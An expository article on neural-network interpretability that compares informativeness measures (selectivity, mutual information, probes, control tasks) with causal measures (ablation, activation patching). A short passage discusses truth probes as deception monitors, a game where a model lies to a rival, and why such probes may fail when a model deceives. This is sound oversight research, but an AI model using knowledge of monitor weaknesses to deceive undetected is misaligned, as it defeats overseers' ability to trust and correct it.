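# Whether the informative components of a neural network are also the causally important ones

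## Two meanings of an important component

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this research involves finding the few parts of a large network that matter for some behaviour, such as telling true statements from false ones or refusing a dangerous request. Researchers can look for parts whose activity correlates with what they are studying, or they can change a part and see whether the network behaves differently. They call the parts found by either method "important", but it is not obvious that both methods find the same parts.

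The first example is truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 language models short statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and recorded the numbers that the models computed at the full stop. A simple classifier trained on those numbers could tell true statements from false ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) treats it as generally accepted that a statement's truth can be read from a model's internal activity. However, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the result depends on how deep in the model one looks, and that it is reliable mainly for facts the model can recall.

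Suppose someone now asks the model whether the statement about Chicago is true, and the output is "FALSE". Did the numbers at the full stop have anything to do with that answer? They may have. It is also possible that the answer came from activity elsewhere, and that the numbers at the full stop are a by-product which nothing later in the model picks up. The classifier's score cannot decide between these, because it would be the same in both cases. It does not even settle what the classifier has latched on to. In Marks and Tegmark's plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model gave to the sentence, so a classifier trained on those alone could score well by tracking how likely the sentence is. (With "not" inserted the correlation became −0.63, which is one reason they included negated statements.)

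### The parts of a language model

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token has a place in the sequence, its token position. At every position the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model popular in this research, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, each of which adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the step from layer $l$ to the next in two parts, leaving out a rescaling operation:

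$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of what earlier parts wrote into it, and we can ask what each part contributed.

The attention term comes from a set of attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. Some of its weights determine which positions it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them. In these models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the end of a sentence is the earliest place where the model can represent whether the whole sentence is true. This is why researchers look for a representation of truth at the full stop. The feed-forward term comes from neurons, which process each position separately. Each neuron computes a single number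 from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, back to the stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns these scores into probabilities. The difference between the logits for "TRUE" and "FALSE" is a convenient measure of the model's answer, and it is more detailed than the answer itself because it can shrink or grow without changing sign.

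Individual neurons are hard to match to concepts because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, given in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), is a working hypothesis called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network can store more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a direction and lets the directions overlap a little. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number in a layer. To read it, one multiplies each number by its weight and adds the products. For example, if a layer held only two numbers, activity of (2, 1) read along the direction (0.6, 0.8) would give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. One way Marks and Tegmark obtained a truth direction was to subtract the average activity over false statements from the average over true ones.

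That method needs labelled examples of the concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite the activity as a weighted sum of candidate directions,

$$x \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + a_3 f_3 + \dots$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the residual stream vector as a weighted sum of directions $f_j$ plus a constant, under a penalty that pushes most of the weights $a_j$ to zero on any given input. Each direction $f_j$ is an SAE feature, and $a_j$ is its activation. Zhang and colleagues say the number of candidate features is usually 16 to 128 times the length of the vector. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to, and many features match something a person can name.

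A "component" is any part of a network that researchers can read or change separately, whether a neuron, attention head, layer, token position, direction or SAE feature. Components overlap. For example, a truth direction at layer 15 runs through the whole residual stream at that layer, so two studies may name different important components only because one counts directions and the other counts positions.

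### Reading a component and changing it

A component is informative if its activity can be used to predict a variable of interest, such as whether a statement is true, which animal is in a picture, or whether the model is about to refuse. Researchers test this without intervening on the network, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, on recorded activity. If the probe predicts the variable better than chance, they call the variable decodable.

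A component has causal influence if changing its activity changes the network's output. Ways to change the activity include removing it (ablation) and pushing it towards a chosen concept (steering).

A component can be both informative and causally important. Beckmann and Queloz recount a 2024 case in which Templeton and colleagues found an SAE feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was informative because it became active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and on pictures of it. When Templeton and colleagues held its activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively uses the feature to produce its output. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the experiment shows that forcing the feature far above its normal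 range can change the output, but not how much the model's ordinary answers about San Francisco depend on the feature. Removing the feature would test this more directly.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, connect the two notions using a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Prediction from recorded activity belongs to the lowest rung, association, and the effect of a change belongs to the next, intervention. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. In their running example, if activity at some layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the layer produces refusal, since an earlier layer could hold some other concept that drives both the activity and the refusal. If replacing the activity changes how often the model refuses, then intervening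 there affects refusal on the prompts tested. This still does not make the layer *the* refusal mechanism or guarantee the same effect on a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt built to get round refusals.

### Present, used, and located here

Sentences such as "the model represents truth at layer 15" run together three questions that need different evidence.

A probe can test whether information is present, but this test is easy to pass. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Because the prompt states the bit, a probe that recovers it from the model's activity may be reading a copy of the input that has survived through the layers. Jayabahu concludes only that the bit can be decoded and makes no claim about whether the model believes or uses it.

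In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding distinguishes between the information a component carries and the network's use of it. In her toy example, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation holds only if the model's activity bears information about parts of speech and the model uses that information to judge grammar. Harding calls these two criteria Information and Use, and adds a third, that a component which represents something must also be able to misrepresent it. She ties all three to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general, and disputes the need for the third criterion. The objection about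 generality has some force for a theory of representation. But measurements of influence are always tied to a task, because they measure a change in some particular output, and a component that does nothing for one task may be essential to another.

The next question is whether this particular component carries the part that the network uses. Harding's Use criterion covers both this question and the previous one, because it concerns the information in a given pattern of activity. They are worth separating because a network can hold the same information in several places. For example, a model's answer may depend on whether a statement is true, and a probe may detect whether it is true from the activity at the full stop, while the model uses a copy of that information from somewhere else.

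Before training any probe, Marks and Tegmark ran their prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the residual stream at every position and layer. They then copied the saved stream into the run with "Chicago", one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far each copy moved the answer towards "TRUE". The end of the statement was one of the places where the copied activity mattered, so they looked for a truth direction there. But each copy replaced the whole stream at that place, thousands of numbers at once, including any other information about Toronto it contained. A truth direction is one weighting of those numbers, so they had to intervene along it separately to find out whether it mattered.

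### Recordings and lesions

Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. They can record from a brain region and relate its activity to what an animal sees or does, or they can inactivate or stimulate the region and observe the animal's behaviour. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* calls these the correlational and causal approaches. Inactivation experiments in rodents and primates have contradicted the expectation that regions whose activity correlates more strongly with an animal's choices contribute more to those choices.

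An experimenter may be able to decode information from brain activity that the rest of the brain does not use. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* therefore distinguishes between the experimenter and the cortex as receivers of information. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* gives the example of the retina: a powerful enough decoder could classify images from retinal recordings, since everything an animal sees passes through the retina, but nobody would conclude that the retina's main purpose is to classify images. *Decoding the Brain* sets out the reasoning behind the opposing view, called the "decoder's dictum": if a simple linear classifier can extract some information, a single downstream neuron could do so too, so decodable information is good evidence that the brain represents it. This reasoning is weak because a neuron that could extract the information may not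 actually do so. *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex* accordingly counts a decodable signal as a functional representation only if it is also in a plausible region and influences later processing.

*Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, by Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, gives the most precise account of the third question. Suppose an animal must move left for a green light and right for a blue one. An observer may be able to work out the colour from either the number of spikes a neuron fires or their precise timing. If the circuits downstream respond only to the number, the animal uses information about colour but not the information in the timing. A probe alone therefore does not show that a network uses the information it finds. Panzeri and colleagues look instead for the intersection, meaning the features of neural activity whose sensory information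 feeds the choice. *MINT*, a software toolbox published in 2025, includes a measure of this intersection. Panzeri and colleagues also sort populations of neurons by role. Instructive populations supply the sensory information that the choice depends on. Permissive ones affect performance without supplying any, for instance through attention. Others have no causal role and hold information only because they inherit it from instructive regions. Silencing a permissive population harms the animal's performance, so it would pass a naive test for "use" even though it does not supply the sensory information. An intervention alone therefore does not show that a component carries the information in question.

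Interpretability research adopted both methods from neuroscience, as *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes. Studies of receptive fields, which identify the stimulus a neuron responds to most strongly, led to techniques that synthesise the image an artificial unit responds to most strongly. The silencing of neurons was adapted as ablation, in which researchers remove units from the network. Silencing one chosen cell in a living brain is technically difficult, but in an artificial network researchers can record every unit, remove any of them and measure the effect on the output. This made it practical to compare the two kinds of importance unit by unit. But in 2024, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues) still described the extent to which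 a unit's activity indicates its causal contribution as poorly understood.

### What depends on the answer

Someone who wants to edit a model, say to stop it from giving dangerous instructions, has to choose which components to change. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual order as locating components first and steering them afterwards, and the locating methods they list include both reading information from components and testing their causal effects. Reading takes less computation. A causal test typically needs a separate run of the model for each component, while a single set of recordings can be used to screen all of them. If informative components were reliably the influential ones, an editor could choose by reading and avoid most of this computation. If they are not, the editor may remove components that merely reflect the behaviour, leaving the behaviour in place and damaging whatever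 else relied on those components. Joshi and colleagues identify it as a common mistake to infer that a component controls a behaviour because the behaviour can be decoded from it.

Causal influence matters for monitoring too, even though a monitor only reads the model. Jayabahu notes that probes for truth are candidates for detecting deception because they need little compute and leave the model unchanged. But a probe has to stay reliable when the model deceives, and the data used to fit it may contain no examples of deception. If every example comes from a situation where the model should answer truthfully, the truth and the expected answer always have the same label, so the data cannot distinguish a probe that tracks one from a probe that tracks the other. When a behaviour runs through the component that the monitor reads, further training that changes the behaviour will probably change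 the reading as well. There is less reason to expect this if the component only correlates with the behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) argues that the features a truth probe weights most heavily need not be the ones that drive the model's answer.

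## Measuring how informative a component is

To test whether informative components are also influential, researchers first need a way to measure informativeness. They use several measures, which can rank the same two neurons differently. For example, suppose a network sorts pictures into ten equally common classes, and two of its neurons are each either on (1) or off (0). Neuron A is on for every picture of a cat and off for all other pictures. Neuron B is on for every picture in five of the classes, including cats, and off for the other five.

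### Scores for a single neuron

The class selectivity index is modelled on measures from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, computed it from a neuron's average activity on each class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the average activity on the class that drives the neuron most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all the other classes. If activity is never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). Neuron A scores 1. Neuron B is also on for four of the nine remaining classes, so it scores (1 − 4/9) / (1 + 4/9) = 0.38. Morcos and colleagues point out that the index is low for a neuron that carries a little information about every class.

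Mutual information takes all the classes into account. Let $T$ be the neuron's activity and $Y$ the class. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the class in bits, which for ten equally likely classes is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the activity reduces it:

$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T)$$

When neuron A is on, the picture must be a cat, which removes all 3.32 bits of uncertainty. This happens only one time in ten. The rest of the time A is off, which rules out cats and removes 0.15 bits. A's mutual information is the weighted average of the two, 0.47 bits. Neuron B cuts the candidates from ten to five whether it is on or off, so its mutual information is exactly 1 bit.

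A neuron can therefore be a perfect detector of one class among many and still have low mutual information. For this reason Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, proposed Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity. For each class $y$, they compare the distribution of the neuron's activity on that class with its distribution over all pictures. The gap between the two is the neuron's "specific information" about $y$, and KL selectivity is the largest such gap:

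$$\max_y \sum_t P(t \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(t \mid y)}{P(t)}$$

Neuron A is on with probability 1 for cats and 0.1 overall, which gives $\log_2 (1/0.1)$ = 3.32 bits. For neuron B, the probabilities are 1 and 0.5, which gives 1 bit. Mutual information is the average of this quantity over all classes, weighted by how common each class is, so KL selectivity is never lower than mutual information.

The difference in class means is the cheapest score, since it needs only averaging and sorting. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, take the neuron's average activity $q(z)$ for each label $z$ and add up the absolute differences between labels:

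$$r = \sum_{z,z'} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

With two labels, this amounts to subtracting one label's mean activation from the other's, which is how Marks and Tegmark found their truth direction. Doubling a neuron's activity doubles its score, even though the activity carries no more information about the label. Mutual information doesn't change under this kind of rescaling.

| Score | Neuron A (one class) | Neuron B (five classes) |
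|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.38 |
| KL selectivity | 3.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Difference in class means, each pair counted once | 9 | 25 |
| Best accuracy at naming the class | 20% | 20% |

Neuron A is more informative by the scores in the first two rows, and B by those in the next two. The two neurons tie on accuracy, because a classifier that sees a single on/off neuron can name only two of the ten classes, one for each state. The appropriate score depends on what one wants to know. A is more useful for telling whether the picture shows a cat, since it supplies all 0.47 bits of that information while B supplies 0.11 bits. B is more useful for telling which of the ten classes the picture shows.

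The scores also disagree in trained networks. Morcos and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with and without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activity during training. Batch normalisation lowered the units' class selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class, so it made them less informative by the first score and more informative by the second.

### Estimating mutual information

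To estimate mutual information from a finite sample of inputs, researchers sort a neuron's activity into a few bins, count how often each bin occurs with each class, and compute the mutual information from those frequencies. They use bins because a neuron outputs a continuous number. If they treated every exact value as a separate state, almost every picture would have its own state, and every neuron would appear to determine the class almost perfectly.

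Amjad and colleagues sorted neuron outputs into two bins in small image classifiers. For neurons whose output is either zero or positive, the bins were "off" (zero) and "on" (positive). Using finer bins hardly changed the ranking of neurons, although in one network KL selectivity rose from the first layer to the second with finer bins but not with two. Two bins also discard the strength of a response. A neuron with activity 1 for cats and 5 for dogs counts as "on" for both, so the estimate doesn't reflect that the neuron distinguishes them.

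Binning is hopeless for a whole layer. With two bins for each of the 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, there would be $2^{4096}$ possible states. Researchers instead train a classifier on the layer and work backwards from its accuracy, using Fano's inequality. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the reasoning. Suppose the classifier's guess $\hat{Y}$ is wrong with probability $P_e$, and there are $C$ classes. Someone who knows the guess and wants the true class can first ask whether the guess is right. The uncertainty about that is $H_2(P_e)$, the entropy of a yes/no question with probability $P_e$. If the guess is wrong, at most $C-1$ classes remain. So

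$$H(Y \mid \hat{Y}) \le H_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2 (C-1)$$

Subtracting the right-hand side from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the information in the guess about the class. The activity must carry at least as much, because the classifier uses only the activity and processing cannot add information about the class (the data-processing inequality). An accuracy of 90% guarantees at least 2.54 bits for ten equally likely classes and at least 0.53 bits for a balanced true/false question.

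The bound can be very loose. It guarantees only 0.06 bits each for neurons A and B at their 20% accuracy, when the true figures are 0.47 and 1. A better bound uses the probabilities the classifier assigns, not just its top guess. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) subtract the classifier's cross-entropy from $H(Y)$. The cross-entropy is the average value of $-\log_2$ of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. In their English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A classifier using BERT's activity reduced it to 0.23, so they could attribute about 3.4 bits of information to the activity.

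### Scores from probes

The classifiers in these estimates are probes, and most interpretability papers report a probe's accuracy directly without converting it to bits. The usual choice is a linear probe. For a yes/no property it computes

$$p(\text{yes}) = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + b)$$

where the $x_j$ are the activities, the $w_j$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The accuracy belongs to the whole set of neurons that the probe reads. To score one neuron, researchers can train a separate probe on each neuron, or train one probe on all of them and rank the neurons by the size of their weights. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), for instance, uses both approaches as baselines when it looks for the best single neuron for a concept, though it ranks neurons in the joint probe by their average contribution to the prediction.

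Probing each neuron alone and comparing neurons' weights in a joint probe can give different answers. If two neurons are exact duplicates, each does equally well alone, but a joint probe may split the weight between them or put all of it on one. Weights also depend on scale, since a neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the prediction. A low weight is therefore poor evidence that a neuron lacks the information.

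Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use probes that read at most $k$ neurons. They tested over 100 properties of text on seven language models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. They measured overall performance, precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the property) and recall (the share of tokens with the property that the probe flags). High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label, such as French nouns when the label is French text. The choice of negative examples also affects what a probe can show. If the data contain only people's names and the label marks which are politicians, a probe cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for anything political.

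Antverg and Belinkov compared three of these rankings (by probe weights, by a probe that assumes activity follows a bell curve, and by the difference in class means) on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In every case the three top-100 lists, out of 768 neurons, had more neurons in common than the one or two expected by chance. They also found that the usual check on a ranking, the accuracy of a probe that reads only the top neurons, reflected the quality of the probe as much as the quality of the ranking. In some cases one type of probe did better on randomly chosen neurons, or even on the bottom of a ranking, than another type did on the top neurons in its own ranking.

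### Probes that memorise

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task by itself, as long as the activity identifies the input. For parts of speech, it could memorise a tag for each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags and keeping that tag wherever the word appears. These random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The probe's "selectivity" is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task, and is unrelated to the class selectivity of a neuron.

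On activity from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is called the probe's selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Both probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could have reached most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units cut accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and barely changed accuracy on real ones. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), so the two measures rank the layers differently.

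Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect a probe of using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success but removes any other relationship between the states and the labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability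 that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

High control accuracy can be due to the component as well as the probe, although the test assumes that only the probe can be responsible. The random labels depend on the word, and some components' activity makes the word easier to recover. Hewitt and Liang themselves suggest this as a reason for the difference between ELMo's layers. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74% on random tags and so looked like the least selective of those tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

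### Shannon information and usable information

Pimentel and colleagues object to limiting the complexity of probes. They argue that if the goal is to estimate mutual information, one should always use the best probe available, because a better probe gives a tighter lower bound. On this view, it does not matter whether the probe "learned the task itself".

Pimentel and colleagues then point out a problem for their own position. BERT almost certainly maps different sentences to different activity, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from the activity. The activity therefore carries exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same is true of any layer that keeps sentences distinct, however little it has done to make the grammar accessible, so mutual information cannot rank such layers. Researchers must have in mind how easily one can extract the information,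 which Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define but did not define themselves.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition. Their example is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. They choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is able to use, and measure how much the best of them gains from seeing $X$:

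$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest without $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does, so a later layer can have more of it than an earlier one.

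Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this definition to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They argued that probing aims to estimate usable information rather than mutual information, and that the choice of probe is a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the property. To account for word identity, they trained one probe on the word's context-free representation alone and another on that representation plus the layer, and took the difference. Measured against an ordinary baseline, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and its second had 0.16. When Hewitt and colleagues counted only information that the context-free representation did not already provide, the layers had 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information about the word itself. *Bridging Functional and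 Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still relies on the same distinction.

Usable information is the better measure for comparing informativeness with influence, because information can affect the output only if later parts of the network can extract it. The objection to mutual information matters less for single neurons because, as Amjad and colleagues note, a threshold is enough to read a neuron whose activation is divided into two bins.

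Linear probes are the natural choice for larger components because, as Gurnee and colleagues note, later parts of the network can read a property stored along a direction in one step. The decoder's dictum rests on the same reasoning. A non-linear probe may be computing the property from simpler ones. Even a linear probe can do this to some extent. If a model has one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", a probe that adds them will seem to have found a "red triangle" feature.

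The result also depends on how researchers define the label. Gurnee and colleagues describe a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could at first recover the state of the board only with non-linear probes, but others later found that linear probes worked if the labels were "current player's piece" and "opponent's piece" instead of "black" and "white". A linear probe may therefore fail simply because the researcher's labels don't match how the model represents the property.

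### What neurons carry jointly

Scoring neurons one at a time can completely miss information they carry together. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two on/off neurons and two classes, where the class depends on whether exactly one neuron is on. Each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the class, but together they determine it. A linear probe on both neurons also misses this information, because it reaches its lowest cross-entropy by ignoring them.

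A less extreme case is common in language models. Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers represent compound words such as "social security" through combinations of neurons. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, so the combination indicates the compound word much more clearly than any one neuron does.

Adding up the scores of single neurons can also count the same information many times. Ten neurons like A, one for each class, have 0.47 bits each and 4.7 in total, but the class label contains only 3.32 bits. Amjad and colleagues saw signs of this in networks trained on handwritten digits, where individual neurons carried more information about the class in the deeper layer. The deeper layer as a whole cannot carry more than the earlier one, by the data-processing inequality, so they inferred that its neurons were more redundant. With KL selectivity, if one class is especially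 easy to recognise, every neuron in a layer may get its score from that class, and a list of the top neurons will not show which neurons are informative about the other classes.

The most informative group of neurons may therefore differ from a group made up of the individually most informative neurons. Four neurons like B can together identify all ten classes if each is on for a different, suitably chosen set of five, whereas it takes nine neurons like A. Four copies of the same B carry no more information than one. Amjad and colleagues recommend partial information decomposition, which divides a group's information into information unique to one neuron, information that several share, and information available only from the combination, but they left that analysis to later work.

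## Measuring how much a component influences the output

The measured influence of a component depends on what researchers change its activity to. Suppose a network has two on/off units, Y and G, and outputs 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Y is set by a fair coin toss, which the network has to report, and G is always on. The output therefore always matches the toss, so accuracy is 100%. G has zero mutual information with the toss because its activity never varies.

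If a researcher sets G to 0, the output is always 0 and accuracy falls to 50%. If the researcher sets G to its average activity instead, the output doesn't change, because the average is 1. Both are standard ways of removing a component, but G looks essential only when it is set to 0.

### Ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, put the common methods into one framework. Let $A(x)$ be a component's normal activity on input $x$, let $M(x)$ be the model's output, and let $M(x;a)$ be the output when the component has activity $a$ instead and the rest of the model runs as usual. The effect of ablating the component is

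$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the new output is from the original one. For next-token probabilities this is usually the KL divergence. The methods differ in the value of $a$:

- Zero ablation uses $a = 0$.
- Mean ablation uses $a = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[A(x')]$, the average activity over the task's inputs.
- Resample ablation uses $a = A(x')$, the activity on another input drawn at random, and averages the effect over many draws.
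- Optimal ablation uses $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}(M(x;a), M(x))]$, the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

All four methods cut accuracy to 50% when applied to Y, because a replacement that doesn't depend on the coin can match it only half the time. When they are applied to G, accuracy is 50% with zero ablation and 100% with the other three. So Y and G are equally important by zero ablation, but only Y is important by the other three methods.

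Zero ablation tests whether the output depends on G being on, which it does. The other methods test whether the output depends on information that G carries about the input, and G carries none. Those methods are the relevant ones for comparing influence with informativeness, but deleting G because of its mean-ablation score would halve the network's accuracy.

Li and Janson describe two ways in which ablation can damage performance. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage done by the replacement value itself, which may make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or may conflict with what other components carry and produce activity unlike any that occurred in training. Setting G to 0 is pure spoofing, since there was no information to delete. Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing among constant replacements. Its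 effect is never larger than that of zero, mean or resample ablation, because zero and the mean are constants and resampling averages over constants, none of which can do less damage than the optimal one.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers have studied closely. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For each attention head and feed-forward layer, they also computed counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's activity with its activity on a matching sentence with different names. This keeps most of the sentence intact, so they regard it as the best of the earlier measures when researchers can construct suitable pairs.

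| Method | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the effect measured by zero ablation was about nine times as large as under optimal ablation, and the effect measured by mean ablation was about three times as large. By Li and Janson's reasoning, all of the excess is spoofing, so most of what the older methods measured was damage done by the replacement value. The ranking of the components also changed, most of all under zero ablation. However, the last column shows agreement with counterfactual ablation, which is not ground truth. A matching sentence shares words with the original, so the replacement can still carry some information about the input.

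The choice of ablation method also affects which circuits, meaning groups of components and the connections between them, seem to explain a behaviour. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections that could do the name task with everything else ablated. With optimal ablation, the best circuit's remaining error was 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. They also tested a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Under the older methods, automated search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less error, which would mean the hand-made circuit was poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, which is reasonable if the hand-made circuit is roughly right.

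### Patching between two runs

Ablation removes everything a component contributes, whereas activation patching changes only what differs between two chosen inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted one, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activity from both runs. The researcher then reruns one prompt with a single component's activity copied from the other run.

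This can go in either direction. Let $D$ be the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Copying clean activity into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests how much of the original behaviour the component restores:

$$\text{restored} = \frac{D(\text{corrupted run, clean component}) - D(\text{corrupted run})}{D(\text{clean run}) - D(\text{corrupted run})}$$

Copying corrupted activity into the clean run, called noising, tests how much of the behaviour is lost:

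$$\text{lost} = \frac{D(\text{clean run}) - D(\text{clean run, corrupted component})}{D(\text{clean run}) - D(\text{corrupted run})}$$

If restoring one component brings the behaviour back, that component's clean activity is sufficient for the behaviour in the corrupted run. If corrupting it destroys the behaviour, its clean activity is necessary in the clean run. The two tests can disagree completely. Suppose a component C depends on two earlier components, A and B:

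| | Restore A only | Corrupt A only |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | Behaviour returns | No effect, because B still works |

A researcher who ran only one of the tests would miss A in one of the two cases. The second row shows redundancy, and something similar happens when a later component makes up for one the researcher removed.

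A component with a high restoration score may still depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". The neuron could not have reached its clean activity without the head, but restoring that activity is enough to restore the answer because the restored value already contains the results of all the clean processing before it.

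Both tests miss anything that the two prompts share. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find components that distinguish the two people, but not ones that make the model answer with a country. It would also never find unit G, because G has the same activity in every run.

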